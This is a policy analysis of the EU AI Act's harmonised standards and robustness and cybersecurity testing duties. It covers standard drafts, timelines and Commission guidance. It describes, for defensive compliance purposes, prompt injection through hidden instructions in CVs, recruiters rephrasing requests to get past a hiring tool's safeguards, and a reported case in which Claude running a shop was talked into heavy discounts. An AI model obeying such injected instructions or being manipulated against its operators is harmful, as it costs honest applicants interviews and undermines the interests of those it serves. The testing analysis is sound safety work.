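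Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice gave the complaint its legal basis. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from an Irish dispute over crushed rock supplied for a building that later cracked. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it, partly because the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld its decision. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal because people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law.

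In its earlier *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission defended transparency as a key principle of the standards organisations but said it was not responsible for what they produce or how they produce it. European Ombudsman Anjinho thought this hard to reconcile with the case law and opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter also observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights, as well as technical ones. One such choice is the pass mark for an attack test, which, for a hiring tool, partly determines how many honest applicants will lose an interview to someone who cheats.

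In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for technical content. It also disputed the claim that industry dominates JTC 21. A March 2025 questionnaire within the committee had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness.

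The questionnaire does not settle the argument. Its published list of categories groups "independents" with civil society, even though the complainant worried that some consultants work for undisclosed clients. A count of experts also does not show who has time to write drafts and attend every meeting. Outsiders can hardly check the results, because they are on CEN-CENELEC's closed platform. The Commission says that even its officials can see there only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them.

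The Commission also had a practical argument against applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that they would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the standards need. This is a good reason to let industry experts take part, but they could still do so if their employers were named.

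The Commission reads *Public.Resource.Org* narrowly on access to documents. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so in its view the public has no comparable right to drafts, minutes or agendas, and releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but reading it may cost money. DIN's catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, with comments open until 20 April 2026.

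The Court has not decided whether the Commission is right. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the judges had ruled only on finished and approved standards and had left open whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. The narrow reading fits the Court's reasoning about legal effects, but it gives the public access to the text only once the content is fixed. The accelerated procedure makes this more serious, because even a commenter who spots a fault at enquiry may have to wait for the next version.

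Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, and her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. These suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC can keep their minutes closed while they finish the remaining standards.

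## Which standards and guidance exist, and what is missing

As of early December 2026, EN 18286 on quality management is still the only finished standard for the high-risk rules. CEN and CENELEC were developing all the others in October, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and has promised further guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

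### The standards, requirement by requirement

The numbers of European standards begin with "prEN" in draft and "EN" after publication. Three CEN-CENELEC drafts entered enquiry, the stage for national comments and votes, in May 2026: *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, *prEN 18229-1* on logging and *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228. A draft on human oversight followed in the summer. German comments on it closed on 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body.

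National comment periods do not match the European ones. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the German deadline for comments on the risk management draft, about six months after the date on the draft's cover. A German date therefore shows that a draft has reached enquiry, but not the exact start or end of the European enquiry.

The stage of four other drafts is less certain. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the groups working on datasets and bias had not yet produced a working draft as of December 2025, and the datasets group needed more contributors. Experts were commenting on a working draft for computer vision. The team for the conformity assessment framework had just restarted and hoped to reach enquiry by February. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data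 sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, still listed all four as under development. That heading also includes drafts in enquiry, so some of the four may be further along than the table suggests.

| Requirement | Standard | Latest known stage | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft of May 2026; German comments closed 11 November 2026 | Formal vote, or publication without one |
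| Datasets (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 | Enquiry |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 | Enquiry |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Entered enquiry 28 May 2026 | Formal vote, or publication without one |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | German draft dated January 2027 | National comments and vote |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | German comments closed 7 October 2026 | Formal vote, or publication without one |
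| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | German project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed | Draft for enquiry |
| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | German project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed | Draft for enquiry |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Entered enquiry 7 May 2026 | Formal vote, or publication without one |
| Accuracy of computer vision (Article 15) | prEN 18281 | Working draft, December 2025; in development, July 2026 | Enquiry |
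| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | Enquiry |

The computer vision standard does not help a provider whose system reads CVs. The closest equivalent for text is ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard on evaluating natural language systems, which was also unfinished in July.

Some of these standards depend on others. The logging draft incorporates requirements from EN 18286, from the risk management draft and from ISO/IEC 24970, an international logging standard that was still in development in July. A provider cannot fully follow the logging standard until those documents are final.

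The logging draft also shows how much detail a finished standard could add to the Act. The Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, but under the draft, if an identified risk could lead to irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Applicants who lose an interview because of a hidden instruction may not find out for years, so a hiring-software company that regarded a lost job as irreversible harm would have to plan to keep logs for much longer.

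At a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025, the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before enquiry and again after publication. ETUC reports that the Commission had already found the cybersecurity draft unfit for citation and that the drafting team was completely rewriting it. The early check adds time but makes a refusal at the last stage less likely.

### How robustness fell behind

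JTC 21 originally planned prEN 18229 in two parts. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité lists logging, transparency and human oversight under part 1, and accuracy and robustness under part 2. Part 2 started late. DIN opened its project for part 1 on 9 April 2024 and its project for part 2 on 15 May 2025.

At the end of 2025, the two parts of EN 18229 seemed to be at similar stages. The Serbian standards body's catalogue entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), lists a comment period on part 2, which covers accuracy and robustness, that closed on 6 January 2026. According to ETUC's newsletter, enquiry was expected to start on 23 January for part 1 and 11 February for part 2.

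Neither draft entered enquiry on those dates, and JTC 21 then divided part 1. The Serbian standards body, ISS, registered a new part 3 on transparency and human oversight on 11 March (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Transparency later moved again and took the part 2 number, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page from StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme that supports standards experts. By July, Luxembourg's list contained three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness.

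Accuracy and robustness returned on 4 August 2026, when DIN began separate projects for them as parts 4 and 5. The split probably helped the more advanced texts. Logging entered enquiry on its own in May, and DIN published the human oversight draft only ten weeks after opening a separate project for it. But robustness had been three weeks behind logging on the December 2025 calendar, and a year later it was at least six months behind.

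The renumbering can mislead anyone looking for the robustness standard. DIN still lists part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes a document on transparency. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, refers readers of its robustness guide to prEN 18229-2, which was correct when part 2 covered robustness.

Robustness is also hard to standardise. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards for the AI Act, argues that a system can be called robust only after someone has decided which aspect of its performance should stay stable, which disturbances it should withstand and where it will operate. A relevant disturbance might be glare on a camera for a surgical robot, or a two-column CV for a hiring tool. In its request, the Commission asks for a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to the system's purpose. The paper finds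 that the planned standards concentrate on rules for all sectors and do not yet offer that choice. The new accuracy part seems likely to continue this approach, because StandICT.eu describes it as "not specific to any particular sector".

The delay matters less for attacks, because the cybersecurity draft deals with adversarial inputs and is among the most advanced. The missing robustness standard matters more for errors, faults and unusual inputs that are not meant to cause harm.

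### Can the standards arrive in time?

EN 18286 is the only standard for the Act that has completed the whole procedure, so it is the best available guide to how long the others will take. Its enquiry lasted 84 days. Revision and the formal vote took another 140 days, and approval took 31. The Commission cited the standard 94 days after that. If JTC 21 skips the formal vote for another standard, it could save up to 140 days.

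The Commission's request to the standards bodies expires on 28 February 2027, and the rules for listed uses, such as hiring, apply from 2 December 2027. Counting back from each date gives the last day a draft standard could enter enquiry and still be ready in time.

| Target | With a formal vote | Without a formal vote |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the request expires | 18 June 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
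| Citation by 2 December 2027 | 18 December 2026 | 7 May 2027 |

On this estimate, the drafts on cybersecurity, logging and risk management can meet both targets. The human oversight standard should be cited in time, but CEN and CENELEC may not approve it before the request expires. The transparency standard has little margin before December 2027. DIN has dated its recent drafts about a month after publishing them, so the German comment period for a draft dated January 2027 probably opens around December 2026.

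The accuracy and robustness standards have almost certainly missed the dates for approval under the current request, since neither had a draft when DIN began the projects in August and DIN lists none now. They can meet the December 2027 target only if JTC 21 sends them to enquiry almost immediately, or by early May 2027 if there is no formal vote. That is possible, because the drafters can start from the old part 2. But the logging standard took more than two years to get from the start of DIN's project to enquiry. If the robustness standard took as long, counting from May 2025, it would enter enquiry in July 2027 and, with a formal vote, be cited in June 2028. It is therefore unlikely to be ready in time for the first hiring tools.

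These are rough estimates. A disputed vote or a second rewrite would add months, and publication forecasts in catalogues are not much help. iTeh Standards forecast EN 18286 for 31 January 2027, a date more than six months after CEN and CENELEC approved it. The CEN-CENELEC draft on cybersecurity is forecast for 12 January 2027 and the one on logging for 30 May 2027, after the request expires.

The Commission can solve the expiry problem by extending its request or issuing a new one, as it did in 2025, but it cannot postpone the high-risk rules in the same way. In November 2025, it proposed making their start depend on the availability of standards or other support tools, but the legislators chose fixed dates. If the robustness standard alone were missing in December 2027, biometric providers would still need a notified body, even if they followed all the other standards.

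### Commission guidance

The guidance closest to completion covers which AI systems count as high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), adoption is planned for the end of 2026. The Commission appears not to have adopted the final text by early December.

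The draft answers several questions that providers might otherwise use to argue their way out of the high-risk class. Finn (2026), in *EU AI Act*, an article for the law firm Arthur Cox, picks out four points:

- Human involvement makes no difference to classification. A hiring tool is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.
- The intended purpose decides, and the provider must assess it before launch. Nobody has to have used the system for that purpose yet.
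- Several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A company cannot escape by selling CV extraction and scoring as separate modules that work together.
- "Safety component" has its own meaning under the AI Act, whatever the term means in other product laws.

The legislators changed the definition of a safety component two months after the draft appeared, so a manufacturer should use the new wording in the Act, even if an example in the draft seems to fit its product.

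The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not be binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Market surveillance authorities will probably still start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that disagrees should record its reasons.

In November 2025, the European Commission listed a dozen sets of guidance in preparation, including guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Six months later, its draft guidance on classification still referred to those guidelines as future work. The amended Act also sets deadlines for guidance on Annex I products and on post-market monitoring, the provider's checks on a system after launch.

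| Guidance | Status | Will it tell a provider how to test? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk classification | Draft of May 2026, final version planned by the end of 2026 | No. It helps decide which systems fall under the testing duties. |
| High-risk requirements | In preparation | Possibly, because Articles 9 and 15 are among the requirements. |
| Substantial modification | In preparation | Probably only when a change calls for a new assessment. |
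| Designation of assessment bodies | In preparation | Unlikely. It concerns the competence of assessors and the procedure for appointing them. |
| Annex I products | Due by 1 August 2027 | Unclear. Its main value may be in fitting the Act together with product law. |
| Post-market monitoring | Due by 2 September 2027 | Probably not before launch, though it may help a provider decide what to measure in use. |

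Guidelines on the high-risk requirements would be the most useful to a test engineer. They could at least explain what evidence of "appropriate" robustness the Commission expects. To replace the missing standard, they would need to add detail to the Act, such as worked examples that specify attacks, sample sizes and acceptance criteria. They would also have to appear early enough for providers to run the tests.

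The guidance on post-market monitoring is due only three months before the rules for hiring and other listed uses begin. A provider must have its monitoring plan ready by launch, so it will have to write a first version without the guidance and correct it afterwards. The Commission originally had to prescribe a template for this plan, but in 2025 it proposed dropping that duty to give companies more flexibility.

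Some requirements of the AI Act may also stop applying directly to makers of regulated products. According to Recital 5 of the amending law, the Commission may limit a requirement where product law protects people at least as well. It must do so through separate legal acts that identify the products and requirements concerned. Until the Commission adopts such an act, a manufacturer should plan to meet all the requirements.

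Providers with a specific legal question can also write to the AI Act Service Desk, which opened in October 2025. According to ETUC, the desk accepts questions to the AI Office in any official EU language and replies by email. Its answers may clarify the assessment route or the timetable, but the desk does not test systems.

### What providers can use in the meantime

A company launching in December 2027 has to design its tests well before then. It can already use several international standards, the European drafts and national guides. None of them gives a presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited any of them in the Official Journal.

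**ISO/IEC 42001** sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. A company that already follows it will have policies, responsibilities and records that it can adapt to EN 18286. National bodies considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in an enquiry from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026. If they adopt it, its number will begin with "EN", but the prefix will not be proof of conformity with the Act.

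**The ISO/IEC 24029 series** covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. Its draft third part covers statistical methods for assessing robustness and was open for an international vote in December 2025. **The ISO/IEC 42119 series** covers AI testing more broadly, and Luxembourg's data sheet listed it as under development in July 2026. Both can help engineers plan tests and describe them in terms other engineers recognise. But international committees wrote them for general use, not to define what Article 15 means by an appropriate level.

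**ETSI**, the third standards organisation that the EU recognises, has published work on securing AI, including TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. TS 104 223 is a reasonable checklist for a software company with little experience of attacks on AI.

International standards can still acquire legal effect indirectly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that European standards may refer to international ones or adopt them in full. The draft logging standard does this with ISO/IEC 24970. If the Commission cites the finished standard, a provider that built its logs to the edition of ISO/IEC 24970 used there will already have done part of the work needed to comply with it.

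**The European drafts** are the closest available indication of what the final standards will require. A hiring-software company can use prEN 18228, the risk management draft, to organise its risk analysis, and prEN 18282, the cybersecurity draft, to plan security tests, which have their own chapter. DIN sells the risk management draft from €173.40 and the human oversight draft from €105.20. JTC 21 may still change any of these texts, so the company should record which version it used and compare it with the published standard.

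AESIA's robustness guide offers practical recommendations until the harmonised standards arrive, and AESIA plans to update it as those standards develop. CEN and CENELEC are preparing a technical report that explains how the standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report will contain neither requirements nor guidance and will give no presumption of conformity.

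A provider can still use all of this material to support its case. Annex IV requires a provider that has applied no harmonised standard to list the other standards and specifications it used. The maker of the recruitment assistant could list ISO/IEC 42001, a dated copy of prEN 18282 and ETSI's specification. If an inspector asked why its attack tests were sufficient, the maker would have to defend the choice of attacks, the number of attempts and the acceptance criterion on their merits.

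## What robustness and security testing the law and the drafts ask for

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act require a provider to test a high-risk system before launch, to set the pass mark in advance and to deal with errors and attacks. They do not specify the pass mark, the tests or the kind of attacker a system must withstand. The draft standards on cybersecurity and risk management add definitions, procedures and records, but leave many of these choices to the provider.

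### The duty to test

Under Article 9(6), tests must help the provider find the right measures against risk. They must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Resistance to attack is one of those requirements, so a provider that never attacks its own system has not done all the testing the Act demands. The Act is more explicit about the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), obliges their developers to conduct and document "adversarial testing". Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 uses that phrase.

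Article 9(8) requires tests before launch, and at suitable points during development, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For a recruitment assistant that scores CVs, the metric might be the share of CVs whose score changes by more than five points when the same content appears in two columns instead of one, and the threshold might be one CV in a hundred. Setting both in advance stops the provider from relaxing them after seeing the results, but the provider can still choose lenient ones at the start. Annex IV requires the responsible staff to date and sign the test reports, which helps an inspector check that the threshold was set before the tests.

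A probabilistic threshold suits layout errors better than attacks, because attackers choose their inputs. The assistant that resisted 38 of 40 hidden-text templates scored 95 per cent and passed the 90 per cent threshold. If the engineers then write ten new templates and all ten succeed, the score falls to 38 of 50, or 76 per cent, and the same software fails. A threshold for attacks means little until the provider has also decided which attacks to use and how hard the testers will try, neither of which Article 9(8) mentions.

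### Errors and attacks in Article 15

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The only help with measurement is Article 15(2), which requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues observe that Article 15 sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds, and that the Act doesn't specify what counts as an appropriate benchmark or who should create and maintain one.

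Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after launch to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this a narrow idea of robustness, centred on technical faults. For example, a backup server would keep the recruitment assistant running after a crash, but the assistant would still misread a two-column CV.

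Attacks come under Article 15(5). A system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components
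- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to cause a mistake
- confidentiality attacks, which extract protected information
- model flaws

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck read Article 15(4) as covering problems with unintentional causes and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate attacks. They point out that the Act does not define "model flaws" and leaves the choice of metric to the provider. They also note that a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but simply "resilient" to attacks. Read literally, the duty on attacks is stricter. A softer reading is more plausible, because the literal one would rule out any hiring tool built on a language model and Article 15(1) uses the word "appropriate". The duty would then depend on what counts as appropriate.

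Researchers have tried to turn these paragraphs into practical tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) takes most of its resilience methods from outside the Act. It borrows two methods from an audit manual. Stress testing exposes a system to extreme loads and unusual cases, and drift detection looks for changes in the incoming data. The paper also includes chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults under production-like conditions. For example, a tester could cut the assistant's connection to its language model halfway through a batch of CVs and check whether any applicants disappear from the list.

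These methods mainly find accidental failures. For attacks, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions, including who might attack a recruitment system and how the system handles white text hidden in a CV. Such questions help a provider remember which attacks to consider, but they don't define what result is good enough. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, classes how suitable accuracy thresholds are and how thorough robustness tests are as "non-binary" matters that must be assessed in context.

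Article 13 requires the provider to state, in the instructions for use, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it tested and that the deployer can expect. An employer could therefore read that the assistant resisted 95 per cent of attacks, but couldn't compare that figure with a competitor's unless the provider also described the attacks.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues say a provider must make two choices before it can measure robustness. One is "robustness of what", meaning which aspect of performance has to stay stable. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, they would rather reject some harmless videos than let a harmful one through. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms. The two systems need different metrics, and a disturbance that hardly affects one metric can greatly worsen another.

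The recruitment assistant's provider has the same choice. It could require that each applicant's score change by no more than five points, or that the same ten applicants stay at the top of the list. The second test measures the harm more directly, because when candidates are closely matched, a two-point change can move someone from tenth place to eleventh, and a recruiter who reads only ten CVs won't see theirs.

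The other choice is which disturbances the system should be robust to. *Lost in Vagueness* separates natural disturbances, such as noise or a different population, from adversarial ones constructed to mislead the system. The disturbances that matter depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, text can change at the level of characters, words or sentences, while images can suffer from blur or bad weather.

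Two published studies of medical image classifiers show how much the resulting robustness tests can differ. One team ran six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, on a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue images. They measured how well it distinguished the images before and after the attacks, and how often the attacks succeeded. The other team trained a classifier to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, and tested it on American X-rays as well. They ran no attacks, so their study doesn't show how the classifier would perform under attack.

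The international ISO/IEC 24029 series does not remove these choices. It covers only neural networks, so a credit-scoring system built from decision trees falls outside it.

| Part | What it covers | Limits for a provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1, a technical report | An overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness | Highly generic, according to Tamponi and colleagues |
| 2 | Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds | The proofs rely on restrictive assumptions |
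| 3, a draft | Statistical methods, expected to cover adversarial inputs and changes in the data | Its level of detail was still uncertain in November 2025 |

Statistical methods compare performance on disturbed inputs with performance on an undisturbed reference set. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Formal methods offer the strongest assurance, but only for the cases the proof covers. Tamponi and colleagues cite one formal measure for text classifiers, the largest "safe radius" around a text within which replacing words cannot change the result. Even if a provider could prove such a radius for the recruitment assistant, the proof would not cover an applicant who keeps every word and adds a paragraph of instructions.

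### What the cybersecurity draft contains

prEN 18282, which entered enquiry in May 2026, is the draft most relevant to hidden instructions. iTeh Standards publishes the draft's contents list, introduction and many of its definitions for free. The test clauses are in the paid text, but their headings and page numbers are public.

The headings set out a sensible order of work. The provider determines the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. It then selects measures (clause 10), tests them (clause 11) and documents the result (clause 12). Clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks or model evasion, takes up about two pages and has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. Clause 10.6, on threats to generative models, including large language models, has no subheadings and takes up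 no more than about a page, although many new systems, such as the recruitment assistant, are built on these models.

Clause 11 fits on four pages. Its section on adversarial testing (11.5) covers general requirements, the identification of relevant attacks, test design and execution, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. "Composite and red-team testing" (11.8), in which testers act as attackers, begins on the same page as the acceptance criteria (11.9) and the first documentation clause. The acceptance criteria therefore fill only part of a page, which leaves little room for separate criteria for surgical robots, exam marking and credit scoring. A short clause could still be strict, since a single sentence could require testers to keep attacking for a fixed number of days.

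How much the attacker is assumed to know can determine the result of a test. An attacker who has the model's internal parameters can calculate which changes to an input will do the most damage, while someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has to search by trial and error. A job applicant may not see the score, but a dishonest recruiter could test many CVs and sell the ones that work. The attacker's time, money and number of attempts also matter, and Article 15 sets no minimum for any of them. If the final standard only required providers to record their assumptions, a provider could assume an applicant who copies one template and never changes it.

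According to its scope clause, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. But the introduction allows a wide exception. Where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This is fair to a company that rents its language model and can't retrain it. Under internal control, however, nobody outside the company has to read the justification before the product goes on sale. The introduction also states that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, which is reasonable.

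The definitions raise a more practical problem. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" compared with a typical one, and its illustration is artificial noise in an image. It defines prompt injection separately. A hidden instruction in a CV could fit several of the terms:

| Term in prEN 18282 | Meaning | Does a hidden instruction in a CV fit? |
|---|---|---|
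| Adversarial example | An input with a small change that causes significantly different, unwanted behaviour | Unclear, because the hidden text may be one line or a whole page |
| Model evasion | An attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of training data, extended to data used while the system is running | Arguably, because the assistant reads the CV while running |
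| Direct prompt injection | Crafted instructions that an attacker gives the system directly | Only if the applicant deals with the system directly |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions embedded in data that the system later processes | Yes |

The overlap matters because a note to the first definition states that adversarial attacks rely on adversarial examples. A provider could conclude that "adversarial testing" means only small changes to the input, and so test misspellings and invisible characters but not inserted instructions. The better reading includes prompt injection, since the draft calls it an attack and clause 10.3 also covers model evasion. The final standard could make this clear in one sentence.

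### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the cybersecurity draft, findings feed into the provider's general risk management system, not a separate one. The draft for that general system, prEN 18228, whose opening pages iTeh Standards also publishes, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Neither the Act nor the draft sets a pass mark, so providers must set their own criteria, under a policy that their management has to approve.

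prEN 18228 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A conscientious provider can use this to translate a test result into consequences. Suppose 300 people apply for each vacancy, three of them hide instructions in their CVs, and the assistant resists 95 per cent of such attempts. On average, 0.15 attempts would succeed per vacancy. Over 1,000 vacancies a year, that makes 150 successful attempts, each of which could cost an honest applicant an interview. The provider would then have to argue that 150 is acceptable, which is harder than arguing that 95 per cent sounds high. The estimate also assumes that real applicants use attacks no better than those in the test, and they have every reason to look for better ones.

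The draft takes its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse from the Act and adds in notes that such misuse can be intentional and includes the behaviour of all relevant types of user. An inspector can therefore argue that a provider can't leave out an attack merely because the attacker would be breaking the rules. The draft also requires a written test plan in the risk management file, so an inspector can compare what the provider planned with what it did.

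Its definition of the state of the art, however, could weaken attack tests. According to a note, the term means generally accepted good practice and does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. That is reasonable for defences, since a small company should not have to install an unproven filter. But an applicant can use a new attack the day after a researcher publishes it, so providers should test against the newest attacks they can find, even though they should be free to wait for mature defences.

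### Users who talk a system out of its safeguards

Article 15 covers faults and outside attackers, but many failures start with someone who is allowed to use the system. A recruiter with a valid login might tell the recruitment assistant that the company needs "a young team" and keep rephrasing the request until it starts marking down older applicants. The recruiter is hardly an "unauthorised third party", and the software has not suffered an ordinary fault.

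A harmless version of this problem occurred in Anthropic's vending-machine experiments, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office shop, and employees who shopped there talked it into steep discounts. When Anthropic later tried an improved version at the *Wall Street Journal*, customers exploited that one too, and it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

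Lawyers disagree about whether such cases fall under robustness or cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) closer to cybersecurity. Gardhouse and colleagues read robustness as the ability to keep working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get around the safeguards. The draft cybersecurity standard gives some support to each side. Its definition of direct prompt injection would fit the recruiter's instructions, but the standard also defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties".

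If the recruiter's behaviour is classed as a robustness problem, a provider that follows only the cybersecurity standard gets no presumption of conformity for it, and the separate robustness standard has not yet reached the enquiry stage. If it is classed as a cybersecurity problem, the provider may be able to rely on a different EU law. Inside a company, the quality team may leave the case to the security team, which may treat the recruiter as a trusted user.

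Article 9 closes part of this gap. It requires the provider to assess foreseeable misuse whoever commits it, so a provider can't justify skipping the test by disputing which category the misuse falls into. But the provider judges the remaining risk by its own criteria. Gardhouse and colleagues add that Article 15's list of vulnerabilities suits AI agents poorly, because someone can lead an agent to cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. A test that scores one answer at a time would miss this. For the recruitment assistant, the tester should hold whole conversations in the recruiter's role and compare the rankings before and after each one.

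### Security certified under another law

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as connected devices and installed software. Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added in July 2026, authorities must treat a high-risk AI system as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The rule already existed, and according to recital 19 of the amendment, legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

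This spares companies from proving the same thing twice, which makes sense for encryption, access control and software updates. But a manufacturer could do that conventional work thoroughly and hardly test the AI model. The legislators foresaw this, and under the recital text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the risk assessment required by the Cyber Resilience Act should consider attempts by third parties to alter an AI system's behaviour, including through AI-specific vulnerabilities. Compliance with that Act also counts only as far as the EU declaration of conformity issued under it covers the requirements of Article 15.

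Properly read, these conditions still require a manufacturer that uses the shortcut to deal with adversarial inputs. The shortcut does not supply the missing pass mark, because the Cyber Resilience Act also asks for an "appropriate" level of security based on risk. It may be stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because it generally requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether a language model's general susceptibility to hidden instructions counts as such a vulnerability, which is a problem for manufacturers that hope to use the shortcut.

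A manufacturer that relies on the Cyber Resilience Act must still show that its system copes with errors, because the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness continue to apply (*Recital 77*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes medical devices and, as a rule, services that customers use only through a website. A surgical robot therefore could not take this route, and the recruitment assistant could probably take it only if employers installed it as software.

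### A ban that turns on whether safeguards work

EU legislators wrote a more demanding test for the Digital Omnibus's ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Many general image generators could produce such images even though nobody built them for that purpose, so the legislators had to decide when the provider of a general tool breaks the law.

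Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the prohibition if the forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" that output. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct any misuse that it observes or that others report. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, even when people try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Under Recital 13, the ban on abuse material does not prevent legitimate red-teaming, so testers can check whether the safeguards work.

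Article 15(5) requires measures against attacks, while this provision concerns whether those measures work. It also describes a rough minimum attacker, someone who uses the product as supplied and tries foreseeable ways around its safeguards but doesn't rebuild it. It applies whether that person is an authorised user or an outsider, so the dispute about jailbreaks does not arise.

The recruitment assistant would face a stricter test under such a rule. The Duke University study found that applicants already hide instructions in real CVs, so the misuse is foreseeable. If a template raises the score each time an applicant uses it, the result is reproducible, and pasting in text requires no technical modification. The provider would then have to demonstrate that its safeguards reliably prevent the manipulation, and showing that the assistant ignores 38 old templates would be weak evidence of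 that.

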